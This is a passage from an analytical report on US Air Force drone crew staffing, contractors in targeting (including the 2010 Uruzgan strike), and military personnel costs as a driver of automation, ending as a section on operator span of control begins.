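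The Get Well Plan also moved some of the workload to Air National Guard units, and the Air Force sought legal changes that would let full-time Guard and Reserve members fly missions around the clock. This reduced the load on active-duty squadrons but did not always add people to the force as a whole, because some active-duty pilots were moving to the Guard. Senior leaders at one base told GAO that crews moved to the Guard, or left the service entirely, to get a break from combat.

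Enlisted personnel were another possible source of pilots. The Army and the Marine Corps already used them to fly drones, but the Air Force held that the job called for an officer, partly because some of the aircraft fire missiles. In November 2013 its chief of staff concluded that enlisted pilots were not necessary. In December 2015 the Secretary of the Air Force approved a program to train them, but only for the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons. GAO reported that 11 enlisted pilots were flying operational missions by March 2018, while 30 were in training and the service had chosen 30 more. The program could free some officers from flying the Global Hawk, but it put no enlisted pilots in Predator or Reaper crews.

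The Air Force also used contractors to support training and fly some missions. GAO criticized it for not first comparing the cost of contractors with that of military or civilian government crews.

### The improvement program and breaks from combat

In August 2015 Air Combat Command began asking Predator and Reaper units about their problems. Its Culture and Process Improvement Program collected nearly 2,500 comments and turned them into 143 initiatives, on subjects ranging from childcare to medals. In February 2018 the Air Force told Congress that 57 percent of the initiatives were complete. In June 2019 it declared "an almost 90 percent solution", stopped tracking the 17 initiatives still open, and closed the office responsible.

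Those figures overstated the results. GAO found that the Air Force could count an initiative as "complete" once Air Combat Command had finished its part and passed the job to another office. The service had marked a new Reaper wing complete when the wing did not exist. Another initiative was meant to keep crews on the same shift for four to six months, but squadrons at the bases GAO visited were still changing shifts every five to eight weeks. The program delivered some of what crews had asked for, including Reaper operations at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, which gave them another place to live. Even so, leaders at several bases worried that airmen would see the program as a broken promise.

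Its most important result was a rule that Predator and Reaper squadrons would alternate between combat and "dwell", the service's term for a period of training, schooling and leave. The Air Force chief of staff approved the rule in January 2017. The squadrons had been in combat without a pause since 2007.

Giving crews regular time away from combat requires many more of them. If squadrons alternate six months in combat with six months out, and those in combat keep ten crews per patrol, the Air Force needs 20 crews for each patrol. If they get a year off after every six months, it needs 30. The cut from 65 patrols to 60 freed 50 crews at the standard ratio, but equal time off for the crews of the remaining 60 patrols would take 600 more. This helps explain why the service could add hundreds of pilots after 2015 and still say it was short of them.

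The Air Force planned to have the policy fully in place in fiscal 2024. GAO confirmed in June 2024 that the service had implemented it, but the length of the breaks differed between commands. In April 2024, Air Force Special Operations Command had adopted six months of combat followed by a year off. Air Combat Command planned to begin alternating six months on and six months off in October 2025.

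At about the same time, on September 18, 2025, the Air Force created the missing wing by turning the group at Shaw into the 25th Attack Wing and giving it two more flying squadrons, based at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Barrow reports in *25th Attack Wing becomes ACC's newest wing* that the change let its crews spend six months in combat and six months resetting. O'Shea reported that one of the added squadrons, formerly the launch and recovery school at Creech, flew its first combat mission on October 13. Lieutenant Colonel Ahmed Nelson, who commands another Reaper squadron, told Nuzzi that "there was no such thing as dwell time" earlier in his career and that airmen now had time to rest.

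### Staffing since 2022

The pilot shortage ended, at least by the Air Force's own measure. The career field has had more pilots than authorized posts since 2022, and in May 2024 it had 115 pilots for every 100 posts, according to GAO. Drone pilots also accepted retention bonuses at a higher rate than pilots of crewed aircraft.

A figure above 100 percent can mean that more pilots have stayed or that the Air Force has authorized fewer posts. Officials said "reduced requirements and high retention" had given them enough people for the new breaks, so both probably contributed. The change is still large for a force that was 20 percent short of pilots in September 2019. No single remedy explains the change. The separate career field gave the service a permanent supply of pilots, and the bonuses may have kept some of them. The cut in patrols helped but was too small to have ended the shortage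 alone.

If each patrol has ten crews and half the squadrons are on a break at any time, the 56 patrols of May 2026 would need 1,120 crews, compared with 650 for 65 patrols without breaks. The actual number could differ because Guard units fly some of the patrols and may follow a different schedule. But if the Air Force keeps to its policy, it will have more crews for each patrol than it did when demand from Iraq and Afghanistan was growing fastest.

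In 2026, the shortage of aircraft is more pressing than the shortage of pilots. Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026) counts 45 Reapers among the 81. *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026) reported in September that members of Congress have proposed halting the Reaper's retirement. If the losses eventually make the Air Force fly fewer patrols, it will have more crews per patrol without training anyone new, unless it also cuts pilot posts.

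## Contractors as drone crews and intelligence analysts

The US Air Force was short of crews and analysts, so it also paid companies to supply them. Contractors have repaired its drones, launched and landed them, trained new crews, flown unarmed patrols and interpreted live video for crews that might be about to fire. US law stops contractors from deciding to use force, but they can say what they think a camera shows to the people who make that decision.

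### The jobs contractors have done

Companies filled staffing gaps from the beginning. *Wielding a "very long, people-intensive spear"* (Clanahan, 2013), a legal study by an Air Force major, reports that General Atomics supplied some of the pilots for the Predator's first sorties and that contractors made up most of the teams that deployed to maintain and operate drones early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Maintenance has remained their biggest job. Just Security's *Drone Contractors* cites a 2012 estimate that contractors filled 75 to 100 percent of maintenance posts for some types of drone.

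Many of the pilots who launched and landed drones near the war zones also worked for companies. *Drone, Inc*, a report by the campaign group CorpWatch, names General Atomics, Aviation Unmanned and Merlin Ramco as employers. It says most of these pilots had flown drones for the Air Force and earned much more after leaving. The Canadian company CAE won a $100 million contract to train 1,500 new pilots.

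In 2015 contractors began flying whole patrols. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force hires civilian drone pilots for combat patrols; critics question legality* (2015) describes two classified contracts. In April the Air Force agreed to lease a Reaper and a control station, with a crew, from General Atomics for a year. Government Executive's *Drone Manufacturer Has Been Flying Spy Missions For Defense Since Early August* (2015) dates the company's first flights to August. That month the Air Force also hired Aviation Unmanned, a three-year-old Texas company, to provide pilots and sensor operators for Reapers the government already owned.

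By November, contractors were flying two patrols a day, while the Pentagon required 60 from the Air Force. Contractors were to fly ten by 2019, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported would be for US Special Operations Command. At the standard ratio of ten crews per patrol, ten contracted patrols would spare the Air Force about 100 crews when it was several hundred pilots short. In September 2016, the New York Times, quoted in OODA Loop's *Air Force, Running Low on Drone Pilots, Turns to Contractors* (2016), reported that the Pentagon was relying more on contractors for reconnaissance over Afghanistan and Iraq.

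The contracted crews flew only surveillance missions. General Carlisle of Air Combat Command told the Los Angeles Times that they could not fire missiles or mark targets with a laser, and that they "are not combatants".

Contracted analysts worked closer to the strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) drew on federal spending records, contracts and job advertisements. It identified eight companies that had supplied the Pentagon with imagery analysts in the previous five years, and linked two more to the work. Special operations forces were among the largest customers.

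| Company | Customer and start | Staff and value |
|---|---|---|
| SAIC, later Leidos | Air Force Special Operations Command, 2007 | 202 contractors, for analysis and other intelligence work |
| L-3 Communications | US Special Operations Command, 2010 | $155 million over five years |
| MacAulay-Brown | Air Force Special Operations Command, 2011 | 187 analysts; the company asked for $60 million over three years |
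| TransVoyant | Marine Corps in Afghanistan, 2012 | Up to $49 million |
| Zel Technologies | Air Force Special Operations Command, 2015 | More than 100 imagery analysts; $12 million in the first year |

MacAulay-Brown's price works out at about $107,000 per analyst per year, including whatever the company kept for overhead and profit.

Contractors were a small minority of exploitation staff in the Air Force as a whole. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported an estimate that about one in ten people in exploitation was either a contractor or a civil servant. By that estimate, nine or ten of the 95 exploitation staff The Guardian counted per patrol would be contractors or civil servants. A contracted analyst whom the Bureau calls John put the contractor share at about an eighth at Hurlburt Field in Florida, the headquarters of Air Force Special Operations Command.

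John worked 12-hour shifts in a team of three or four. One analyst watched the video, and another, the screener, decided what to type into a chat channel that the drone's crew could read. John said that crews tended to interpret anything a screener typed "in the most hostile way", and that a message was hard to take back. When events moved quickly, a crew might stop consulting the screener, partly because the analysts received the video slightly later than the crew did.

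### What the law reserves for officials

Federal agencies may not contract out an "inherently governmental" function. *Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (Luckey, Grasso and Manuel, 2009) defines this as work so "intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. A civil servant would satisfy that requirement, but the Pentagon requires military personnel for combat.

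According to *Contractors in the "Kill Chain"?* (Kels, 2016), a 2011 policy letter from the Obama administration listed combat as inherently governmental. Pentagon policy reserves combat operations for the military and defines them as "deliberate destructive and/or disruptive action" against another state's forces or other armed groups (Kels, 2016). Officials apply these limits through Department of Defense Instruction 1100.22, which covers the choice between service members, civil servants and contractors for each kind of work. The department amended the instruction in December 2017 (Department of Defense, 2017).

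A defense procurement rule, *207.503 Policy*, requires officials to apply the instruction to each contract. They must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental and that the instruction does not bar the private sector from doing any of it for another reason.

Contractors may interpret drone video but not order a strike, which would mean deciding to use force. An analyst who reports a possible weapon is supplying evidence, which a commander can reject. An Air Force colonel told the Los Angeles Times in 2011 that contractors were only "making an assessment", though it "may generate a decision" by a commander. An Air Force spokesman added that someone in uniform had to review any contractor analysis that contributed to targeting.

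Air Force lawyers have disagreed about how close to a strike a contractor may work. Lieutenant Colonel Duane Thompson argued in 2008 that anyone passing target identifications to a crew about to attack should be in uniform, but had fewer objections to civilians doing intelligence work further from the fighting. Charles Blanchard, the service's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, was comfortable with "some contractors sprinkled in", because many people usually watch the same target. He objected to a contractor telling a commander where the target was, unless the commander could confirm it independently.

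Clanahan wanted only military pilots and sensor operators on drone crews. He described a drone mission as six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack it, attack, and assess the result. A contracted crew on an unarmed Reaper can do the first three, and another aircraft can then attack. Clanahan was less strict about analysis, which he considered "closely associated" with inherently governmental work, according to sUAS News' *Drones* (2012), but he still called the Air Force's overall reliance on contractors "excessive".

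Contractors' status under international law doesn't depend on procurement policy, so their work can count as direct participation in hostilities without being "combat" under that policy. Clanahan wrote that the law of war prohibits civilians from taking a direct part in hostilities. Kels, also an Air Force lawyer, called this a common mistake. He argued that civilians may take part, but become lawful targets while doing so and may face prosecution for acts that a soldier could commit legally. Kels's view is stronger, since such participation can be lawful under the Pentagon's own Law of War Manual.

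The Pentagon has had trouble applying its own categories consistently. It asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises it, to examine how its branches differed in deciding which posts needed a service member, with unmanned systems as one focus.

### The Uruzgan strike

A contractor led the seven screeners watching the Afghan civilian convoy that US forces attacked on February 21, 2010. Helicopters fired on its three vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 people through Uruzgan province. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives a toll of up to 23 dead and 12 injured. (Some later accounts wrongly say that the Predator fired.)

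The lead screener worked at Hurlburt Field for SAIC, which had a $49 million contract to help the Air Force analyze video and other intelligence. The Los Angeles Times reported that her husband was one of the six enlisted analysts under her. She combined their observations with her own and sent them by chat to the Predator's crew at Creech. The pilot spoke by radio to the controller with the ground force, a special forces unit working with Afghan troops near the village of Khod. The Army captain in command there had no direct contact with the screeners.

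The military released its investigation file in 2011, and Geographical Imaginations' essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses it to follow the messages minute by minute. The crew treated reports of weapons and reports of children very differently.

| Local time | What the screeners reported | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | The pilot passed it on at once as a "possible rifle" |
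| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child, then two, near the SUV | The crew disputed it, and the pilot passed on "two possible children" |
| 5:40 | A man helping a child into the SUV | The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners |
| After 6:17 | An adolescent near the SUV | The sensor operator said that "teenagers can fight" |

The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The sensor operator said, "I really doubt that children call". When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The screeners' supervisor had doubled the number of people in every position.

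Some of the screeners' reports made the convoy sound more dangerous. The lead screener described "military aged males" with "possible weapons", although she acknowledged that the video did not show what the men were carrying. She later relabeled the children "adolescents", even though she estimated that they were between 7 and 13. But she also reported that the vehicles had turned off the road and were no longer heading toward the US troops.

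Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, mostly blamed military personnel. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes him calling the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that the crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan had also failed to analyze the situation for the captain. At the Kandahar post, the officer on watch had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. Nobody there consulted a military lawyer, according to Geographical Imaginations. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The public summary of the findings did not mention contractors.

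McHale was surprised to learn that the lead screener was a contractor. The Army's special operations command suggested that a contractor had a potential conflict of interest and might avoid "a definitive call" for fear of liability or losing the contract. McHale accepted that a company's interests differ from the military's but found "no action or inaction by screeners that negatively influenced the engagement".

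Clearing the contractor's team of all blame seems slightly generous, because describing a seven-year-old as an adolescent made it easier for the crew to imagine a fighter. But Clanahan's claim that the decision to fire rested largely on a contractor's analysis is harder to defend. The contractor's team had reported children more than once, and the crew argued with those reports and weakened them. The rule that someone in uniform must review a contractor's analysis is meant to catch the contractor's mistakes, but at Uruzgan the military crew downplayed a correct warning.

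There is no sign that the crew doubted the screeners because a contractor led them. The other six screeners were airmen, and an all-military team would have sent its warnings through the same chat channel to the same pilot.

### The case for contractors, and against

The main argument for contractors is speed. A company can hire people who already have the training and a security clearance, while the Air Force may need years to train and clear its own. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2011 that US drone operations would "grind to a halt" without civilian contractors. John told the Bureau that even a few contractors allowed airmen to take leave.

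But nearly all contracted analysts, and most of the launch pilots CorpWatch describes, came from the military. A company that pays better than the Air Force may be hiring the people the Air Force is struggling to keep. The document approving Aviation Unmanned's contract cites the lack of cleared and qualified Reaper pilots as "a major concern". Contracting can keep experienced people in the work after they leave the service, but it adds fewer people to the total workforce than the contract supplies.

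Experience is a stronger argument for using contractors. One analyst told the Bureau that airmen often arrived straight from high school and moved to another post around the time they became competent. Contractors were older and could stay. When a contract changed hands, analysts often moved to the winning company and kept doing the same work.

Whether contractors save money is unclear, because the Air Force hired them without the cost comparison that GAO wanted. John thought they were cheaper because the government did not have to pay for their training, pensions and health insurance. *Who Flies the Pentagon's Drones*, by the American Federation of Government Employees, quotes a letter in which the union's president called both military and contracted crews "more expensive" than civil servants. The union represents civil servants, so it has an interest in the answer. Civil servants could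 provide the same continuity as contractors while remaining under the government's direct authority, but the Pentagon's rules would still keep them out of combat.

The case against contractors rests mostly on accountability. Military law does not cover a civilian analyst in Florida the way it covers an airman at the next desk. Blanchard said commanders had "a lot more authority" to act on mistakes by people in uniform. A company can fire an analyst more easily than the Air Force can discharge an airman, and John said this kept contractors careful. Firing is useful against poor work but is a weak response to a wrongful death. Just Security adds that some courts have shielded contractors from lawsuits over their conduct on the battlefield.

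Fear of dismissal can also affect what an analyst reports. John described each call as a gamble with someone else's life, which gave him a reason to "play as safely as I can". The Army's special operations command worried about this kind of caution. An analyst who is slow to report a weapon may protect a farmer carrying a spade but leave soldiers exposed to an ambush. The problem is not unique to contractors, since an airman who feared blame might be just as cautious.

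Oversight of the companies has been uneven. Jerome Traughber, a former Air Force program manager, told the Bureau that the service quickly replaced companies that performed badly, but acknowledged that contract monitors had more work than they could handle during the surge in Afghanistan. Daniel Gordon, a former head of federal procurement policy, said agencies avoided giving companies bad ratings because they feared lawsuits. Budget caps introduced in 2013 reduced the value of contracts, and analysts' pay fell by 15 to 20 percent, according to an executive at one of the companies. An analyst said this was driving good people away.

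### Less supervision, or supervision by different people

A contracted analyst watches the same video an airman would, so contracting does not in itself reduce the human attention given to each aircraft. If the Air Force has nobody else for the seat, hiring a contractor increases the number of people watching, whereas giving a crew a second aircraft divides its attention. Contracting does change the commander's authority over the person watching.

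Military review of contractors' work could still become less rigorous. An analyst told the Bureau that officials leaned on experienced contractors as a "right-hand man". A young officer who knows less about video than the contractor may do little more than agree. Laura Dickinson, a law professor who studies military contracting, warned that if contractors greatly outnumbered officials, the ban on contractors making targeting decisions "could become meaningless".

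The one-in-ten estimate for 2015 suggests that the Air Force was far from that point. But the ratio may not reflect how much influence a contractor has. At Hurlburt in 2010, there was one contractor to six airmen, and the contractor decided what the team reported. MacAulay-Brown's later contract barred its employees from commanding or supervising military personnel. If the Air Force enforced that clause, it ruled out the arrangement used at Uruzgan without removing any contractors.

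### Contractors in 2025 and 2026

Some of the original reasons for hiring contracted crews no longer apply. The Air Force is no longer short of drone pilots, and it needs few launch pilots overseas because its drones can take off and land automatically. Neither change reduces the need for people to interpret video or repair aircraft.

In November 2024, the Department of Defense replaced its main instruction on contractors in military operations (Department of Defense, 2024). The new instruction covers managing contractors and deploying them for operations outside the United States. Much of the most sensitive contracted work that the Bureau described took place in Florida.

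Software companies now play a larger part in targeting. The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people used it. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

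It is much less clear whether software companies' employees work inside the cells that choose targets. There appears to be no published count of them. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes technical experts working beside military staff during the Iran war at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. This shows how closely programmers and operators can work in wartime, but not that company engineers help pick targets.

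A company can also influence targeting without having staff present, because its engineers help determine which possible targets an officer sees first. The procurement rules were written to cover people working under contract. An officer who approves a target suggested by Palantir's software has still made the decision, so the arrangement probably satisfies those rules even if the officer had only seconds to review it. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed in Iran, and that its users may have been unable to keep up.

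## The cost of military personnel as a reason to automate

Bonuses, new pilots and contractors are all ways to fill vacancies with people. Many defense writers have argued that the United States cannot afford to keep doing this, because military personnel are expensive and their cost keeps rising. If they are right, the Pentagon has a lasting reason to give each operator more aircraft, even now that the Air Force has enough drone pilots.

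The argument starts with the end of the draft in 1973. A government that conscripts soldiers can pay them little, but one that relies on volunteers has to compete with civilian employers. Civilian wages tend to rise faster than prices because workers with better tools produce more. An analyst can't watch two hours of live video in one hour, but the Air Force still has to raise the analyst's pay to keep up with civilian wages. (Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.) Health care and pensions add to the cost. If software gets cheaper in the meantime, then each year there are more jobs that a machine could do for less money, and planners replace the people who do them.

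### What a service member costs

For *Military Compensation* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) divided the Pentagon's spending on pay, benefits and pensions by the number of full-time service members. Adjusted for inflation, the cost per person in the 2024 budget request was 184 percent higher than in 1973, a rise of about 2 percent a year. Most of the increase came between 1999 and 2011, when the cost rose 70 percent, or about 4.5 percent a year. Had it grown at the same rate as the cost of the Pentagon's civilian employees, it would have risen 29 percent. The Pentagon has to compete for civilians too, so ordinary competition for workers probably explains less than half of the 70 percent increase.

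Decisions by Congress caused much of the rest of the increase. Congress restored a more generous pension, raised basic pay faster than private-sector wages, gave older military retirees extra health coverage and increased the housing allowance until it covered the full cost of housing. The cost per person leveled off around 2010 and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, when Congress had capped federal spending.

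According to Air Force Times' *Drastic changes to military pay benefits needed to meet rising personnel costs* (2021), the average cost of an active-duty member rose from $89,000 in fiscal 2001 to $136,000 in fiscal 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Some of the increase came from a larger share of officers, who grew from less than 14 percent of the active force to nearly 18 percent over the same period. That shift would have raised the average even if nobody's pay had gone up.

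*FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing on military pay, quotes a newer CBO estimate that the cost per member in 2026 is 4.1 times its 1970 level. The earlier starting point probably accounts for part of the difference from the 2023 estimate, because in 1970 the government was still drafting men and did not need to pay them a market wage.

Pay has also begun to rise quickly again. The law ties the annual raise to private-sector wage growth, but in April 2025 the most junior troops received another 10 percent on top of that January's 4.5 percent. For 2027 the president proposed raises of 5 to 7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent under the legal formula. By July 2026 the House Armed Services Committee had backed the proposal, while the Senate Armed Services Committee had kept to the formula. A legally required review found in 2025 that military pay was already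 "more than adequate", according to CRS.

The Pentagon pays only part of the cost of a service member. Woodward (2026), a CBO analyst, estimated that benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs cost about $90,000 a year for each active-duty member, if the government counts them during the member's service. A typical junior enlisted member with a family cost the Pentagon $110,400 in 2023, so the full cost to taxpayers may be closer to $200,000. A Pentagon planner who automates a post saves only the department's share, so the incentive to automate is weaker than it would be if the department paid the full cost.

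CBO's figures also allow a rough estimate of the personnel cost of a drone patrol. The median officer cost $180,500 in 2023. At the median rates, a pilot and a sensor operator together cost about $291,000 a year, and the ten crews for one patrol cost about $2.9 million. If each of the other 150 people cost as much as the median enlisted member, a patrol would cost about $19 million a year and all 56 patrols about $1.1 billion. That is about half a percent of the $230 billion the Pentagon requested for military compensation in 2024, so drone patrols are too small a part of the personnel budget to affect it much.

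### Forecasts that personnel would consume the budget

In the early 2010s, several writers expected personnel costs to crowd out all other Pentagon spending. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, calculated that personnel costs would take up the entire defense budget by 2039 if they kept growing at the same rate and the budget rose only with inflation. *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, an article on CSBA's website, cited that forecast alongside a claim that many robots cost a tenth as much as a soldier in the field.

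The argument reached senior officials through *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense a few months later. According to the report, compensation per active-duty member grew 57 percent after inflation between fiscal 2001 and 2012. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Rapid Growth in U.S. Military Personnel Costs* (2019) found 42 percent for the same years, so the two figures must cover different things. Work and Brimley assumed that growth would slow to its historical 2.6 percent a year while defense budgets stayed flat or fell. On those assumptions, personnel could take 46 percent of the budget by fiscal 2021.

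The table compares that forecast with other years. The 2026 figure comes from CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (2026) and covers only the military personnel accounts, which exclude health care for serving members.

| Fiscal year | Personnel's share of the defense budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 34% | CBO |
| 2001 | 30% | Work and Brimley |
| 2012 | 34% | Work and Brimley |
| 2021 | 46% (forecast) | Work and Brimley |
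| 2024 | 27% | CBO |
| 2026 | 20% (personnel accounts only) | CBO |

The definitions vary, but the differences are too small to make the forecast correct. The cost per person stopped growing soon after the years on which Work and Brimley based their projection, and defense budgets recovered. The 2026 share is unusually low because the request included $113 billion from a one-time spending law, almost none of it for personnel. Without that money the share would be about 23 percent.

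A falling share would also fit the economic argument if the Pentagon had replaced many people with machines. CBO attributes the decline since 1980 to a smaller force, but most of the cuts came after the Cold War ended and before the Predator first fired a missile.

Uniformed personnel are only part of the workforce. In *Approaches to Reducing the Department of Defense's Compensation Costs* (2023), David Mosher of CBO told senators that military and civilian employees together accounted for about a third of the department's budget. With service contractors, the share was between a third and a half, a range he could not narrow because the Pentagon's data on contractors are incomplete. A commander who replaces an airman with a contractor may therefore appear to save on personnel while the total cost stays the same or rises.

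### Whether drones have replaced people

CSIS made the economic argument that remotely crewed systems let the military "substitute technology for labor", which becomes more worthwhile as labor gets more expensive and technology gets cheaper. Its own data on drones did not support this. The Air Force spent about as much on personnel for each Predator as for each F-16, and about as much for each Reaper as for each F-22 stealth fighter. The drones flew in addition to crewed aircraft, so the new units added to the Air Force's staff and costs.

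CSIS still recommended that one operator control several aircraft where possible, calling operators the "most expensive and scale-limiting component of labor". Each pilot is expensive, but pilots and sensor operators make up only about 15 percent of the people needed for a patrol. CSIS expected larger savings in work with lower peacetime demand. A robotic ship or tanker aircraft could sit in storage while its operators trained on simulators, which is impossible for a drone that commanders want in the air every day.

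*Changing the Tooth-to-Tail Ratio Using Robotics and Automation to Beat Sequestration* (2015), by Air Force Captain Rachael Nussbaum, proposed automating jobs in the military's "tail", the large majority of personnel who are not in direct contact with an enemy. Sequestration was the set of automatic budget cuts then in force. Robots that repaired aircraft or moved supplies would reduce the number of support staff without taking any attention away from a strike. A paper for AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, argued more generally that the US military had sought more autonomy because manpower was the biggest cost of owning any military system.

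The military has simpler ways than automation to reduce personnel spending. According to Mosher, CBO estimated that replacing some military personnel with civilians would reduce annual appropriations by $18.5 billion over ten years, and that capping pay raises would reduce them by $22.4 billion, though increases in other federal spending would offset part of both. The Air Force could also use enlisted drone pilots, as the Army does. At CBO's median rates, an enlisted member costs about $70,000 a year less than an officer, and each aircraft would still have its own pilot.

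The Atlantic Council, another think tank, used the Predator to question whether unmanned systems are cheaper. That doubt was better founded than the council's claim that service members are the most expensive single item in the annual budget. The claim is wrong if it refers to the military personnel accounts. The Pentagon requested $195 billion for those accounts in 2026 and $362 billion for operation and maintenance, which covers civilian staff, repairs and much of the military's health care.

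### Other reasons for buying unmanned systems

Saving lives is the most obvious alternative explanation. Gartzke, in *Blood and robots*, asked whether war would become "costless" in human terms as machines replaced people on the front lines. The wish to save lives explains why the Air Force would remove the crew from an aircraft and then employ 170 people on the ground to operate it. But those people face little danger, so a government that only wanted to avoid casualties would have no reason to reduce their number.

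Militaries would have reason to automate even if operators cost nothing, because enemies can jam communications and some threats require fast reactions. A crew in Nevada cannot direct an aircraft after an enemy has cut the link. Work and Brimley expected autonomous software to be useful where reaction time was critical or communications were fragile, and noted that some shipboard defenses could already operate fully automatically. Such software can take over a decision without eliminating anyone's job, since the operator may still be at the console when the link fails.

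A military facing a strong enemy needs more forces. Work and Brimley predicted that the spread of guided weapons would make mass, the quantity of forces, more important again. They expected the United States to get that mass from unmanned systems because people and crewed aircraft both cost too much. Under this argument, the military may employ as many operators as before, but each would supervise more aircraft.

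In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald reject the idea that technology develops independently of human choices. They ask why remotely piloted aircraft dominate the US unmanned arsenal when guided munitions dominated earlier, and look for the answer in the beliefs of the people who chose the weapons. According to a summary from MIT, these beliefs are that technology drives revolutions in warfare, that the military must protect its own people, and that each service has a particular identity. A chapter for the Hoover Institution, Schneider's research center at Stanford, argues that capacity and technological development are often secondary to such beliefs and to individuals who champion a system.

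The Air Force's insistence on officers as drone pilots suggests that labor costs are not its main concern, since enlisted operators like the Army's cost far less. In its defense law for fiscal 2017, Congress directed the Air Force to use a significant number of enlisted operators, according to CSIS, but by 2021 the service had not announced plans to let them fly the Reaper.

Schneider and MacDonald's article *Looking Back to Look Forward* (2023) treats economic and political cost as central to whether autonomous systems will transform war. But they object to the assumption that the services weighed costs and benefits rationally when they built the present arsenal. The CIA's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026) criticizes the book for leaving out the agency's own part in developing and using the Predator. This is a serious omission because the CIA did not have the Air Force's pilot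 culture, so its experience would have been a good test of how much culture mattered.

### Countries that are short of people

In a volunteer force, a shortage of people is partly a matter of pay, because the government can offer more. In 2023 the Pentagon was struggling to recruit even though military pay exceeded the cash compensation of 90 percent of comparable civilians, according to CBO. The shortage did not last, and in fiscal 2025 the services met an average of 103 percent of their active-duty recruiting goals (Jowers, 2025, *Military recruiting off to 'strong start' for fiscal 2026, DOD says*).

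Recruiting was also strong in fiscal 2026. The Air Force met its goal with 31,950 recruits (Stassis, 2026, *Air, Space forces hit recruitment goals, set higher 2027 targets*), and the Marine Corps met its own with 31,250 enlisted recruits (Stassis, 2026, *Marine Corps meets 2026 goal with over 31,000 new recruits*). The Army Reserve reached its target for the first time in a decade (Seck, 2026, *Army meets Reserve, Special Forces recruiting goals for first time*). The Navy passed its goal of 45,000 and had met its target three years running (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*). The Navy's recovery therefore began before the large raise for junior troops in April 2025, so the raise cannot fully explain it.

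Ukraine could not solve its shortage of soldiers with pay. In April 2024, after two years of full-scale war, it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. It also came to rely on very large numbers of small attack drones. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Such machines spare infantry, whom Ukraine finds hardest to replace, but a small attack drone usually needs its own pilot and often others to prepare it. Ukraine has therefore moved scarce people from trenches to control screens, and the shortage of operators remains a reason to let one person control several drones.

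South Korea has conscription but too few young men. It had about 450,000 active troops in 2025, down from about 690,000 in the early 2000s. Higher pay cannot fix the shortage, because too few boys were born twenty years ago. Conscripts have also become more expensive, with a conscript sergeant's monthly pay rising from about 216,000 won in 2017 to 1.5 million won (roughly $1,000) in 2025.

Japan has an aging population and no draft, so its forces compete with civilian employers for a shrinking number of young people. In fiscal 2023 they recruited about half the people they sought. Japan's December 2022 defense plan called for replacing its attack and observation helicopters with drones.

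A country in this position may automate a post even when the machine costs more than the person did. The United States, where recruiting has recovered, would normally do so only if the machine were cheaper or did the job better.

### Separating the price of people from the price of aircraft

Writers often combine the cost of people and equipment in a single number. FAS's *Average U.S. Troop Cost Nearly Doubled Since 1980* reported a 2015 CRS calculation that the cost per US service member rose from $200,000 in fiscal 1980 to $390,000 in the fiscal 2016 request. CRS divided all defense spending, including weapons, by the number of troops, so the figure rises when the Air Force buys a more expensive fighter, even if pay stays the same. *20YY* treated personnel and aircraft costs separately but argued that both would shrink the force. *Think Tank*, a news report on the study (Weisgerber 2014),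 opened with personnel costs and a falling budget as the reasons the Pentagon might replace humans.

The cost of personnel and a shortage of personnel are separate reasons to give each drone crew more aircraft. Giving a crew a second aircraft saves money on personnel only if the Air Force then cuts posts. If it flies more patrols instead, as it did whenever it could, the personnel bill stays the same. But when people are scarce, a second aircraft is useful because the same crews can fly more patrols. The Air Force was short of people for most of the 2010s, when even retention bonuses worth up to a fifth of what the median officer cost in 2023 did not fill its posts.

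A Reaper costs roughly $30 million, about as much as ten years of compensation for the ten crews that staff one patrol, so the losses over Iran give the Pentagon good reason to want cheaper drones. But with cheaper aircraft, crew compensation becomes a larger share of the total cost. If the Air Force bought ten drones at $3 million each instead of one Reaper, keeping all ten in the air around the clock, with ten crews for each, would cost about $29 million a year in crew compensation, nearly as much as the drones' purchase price. The pressure to put one crew in charge of several aircraft can therefore grow even if military pay does not rise.

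## How many aircraft one operator can oversee

How many aircraft one person can control depends heavily on what that person has to do for each one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) noted in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that earlier simulations had put the number anywhere from 1 to 12. Cheaper drones may strengthen the financial case for giving one crew several aircraft, whether or not the crew can handle them.

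### What the ratio counts

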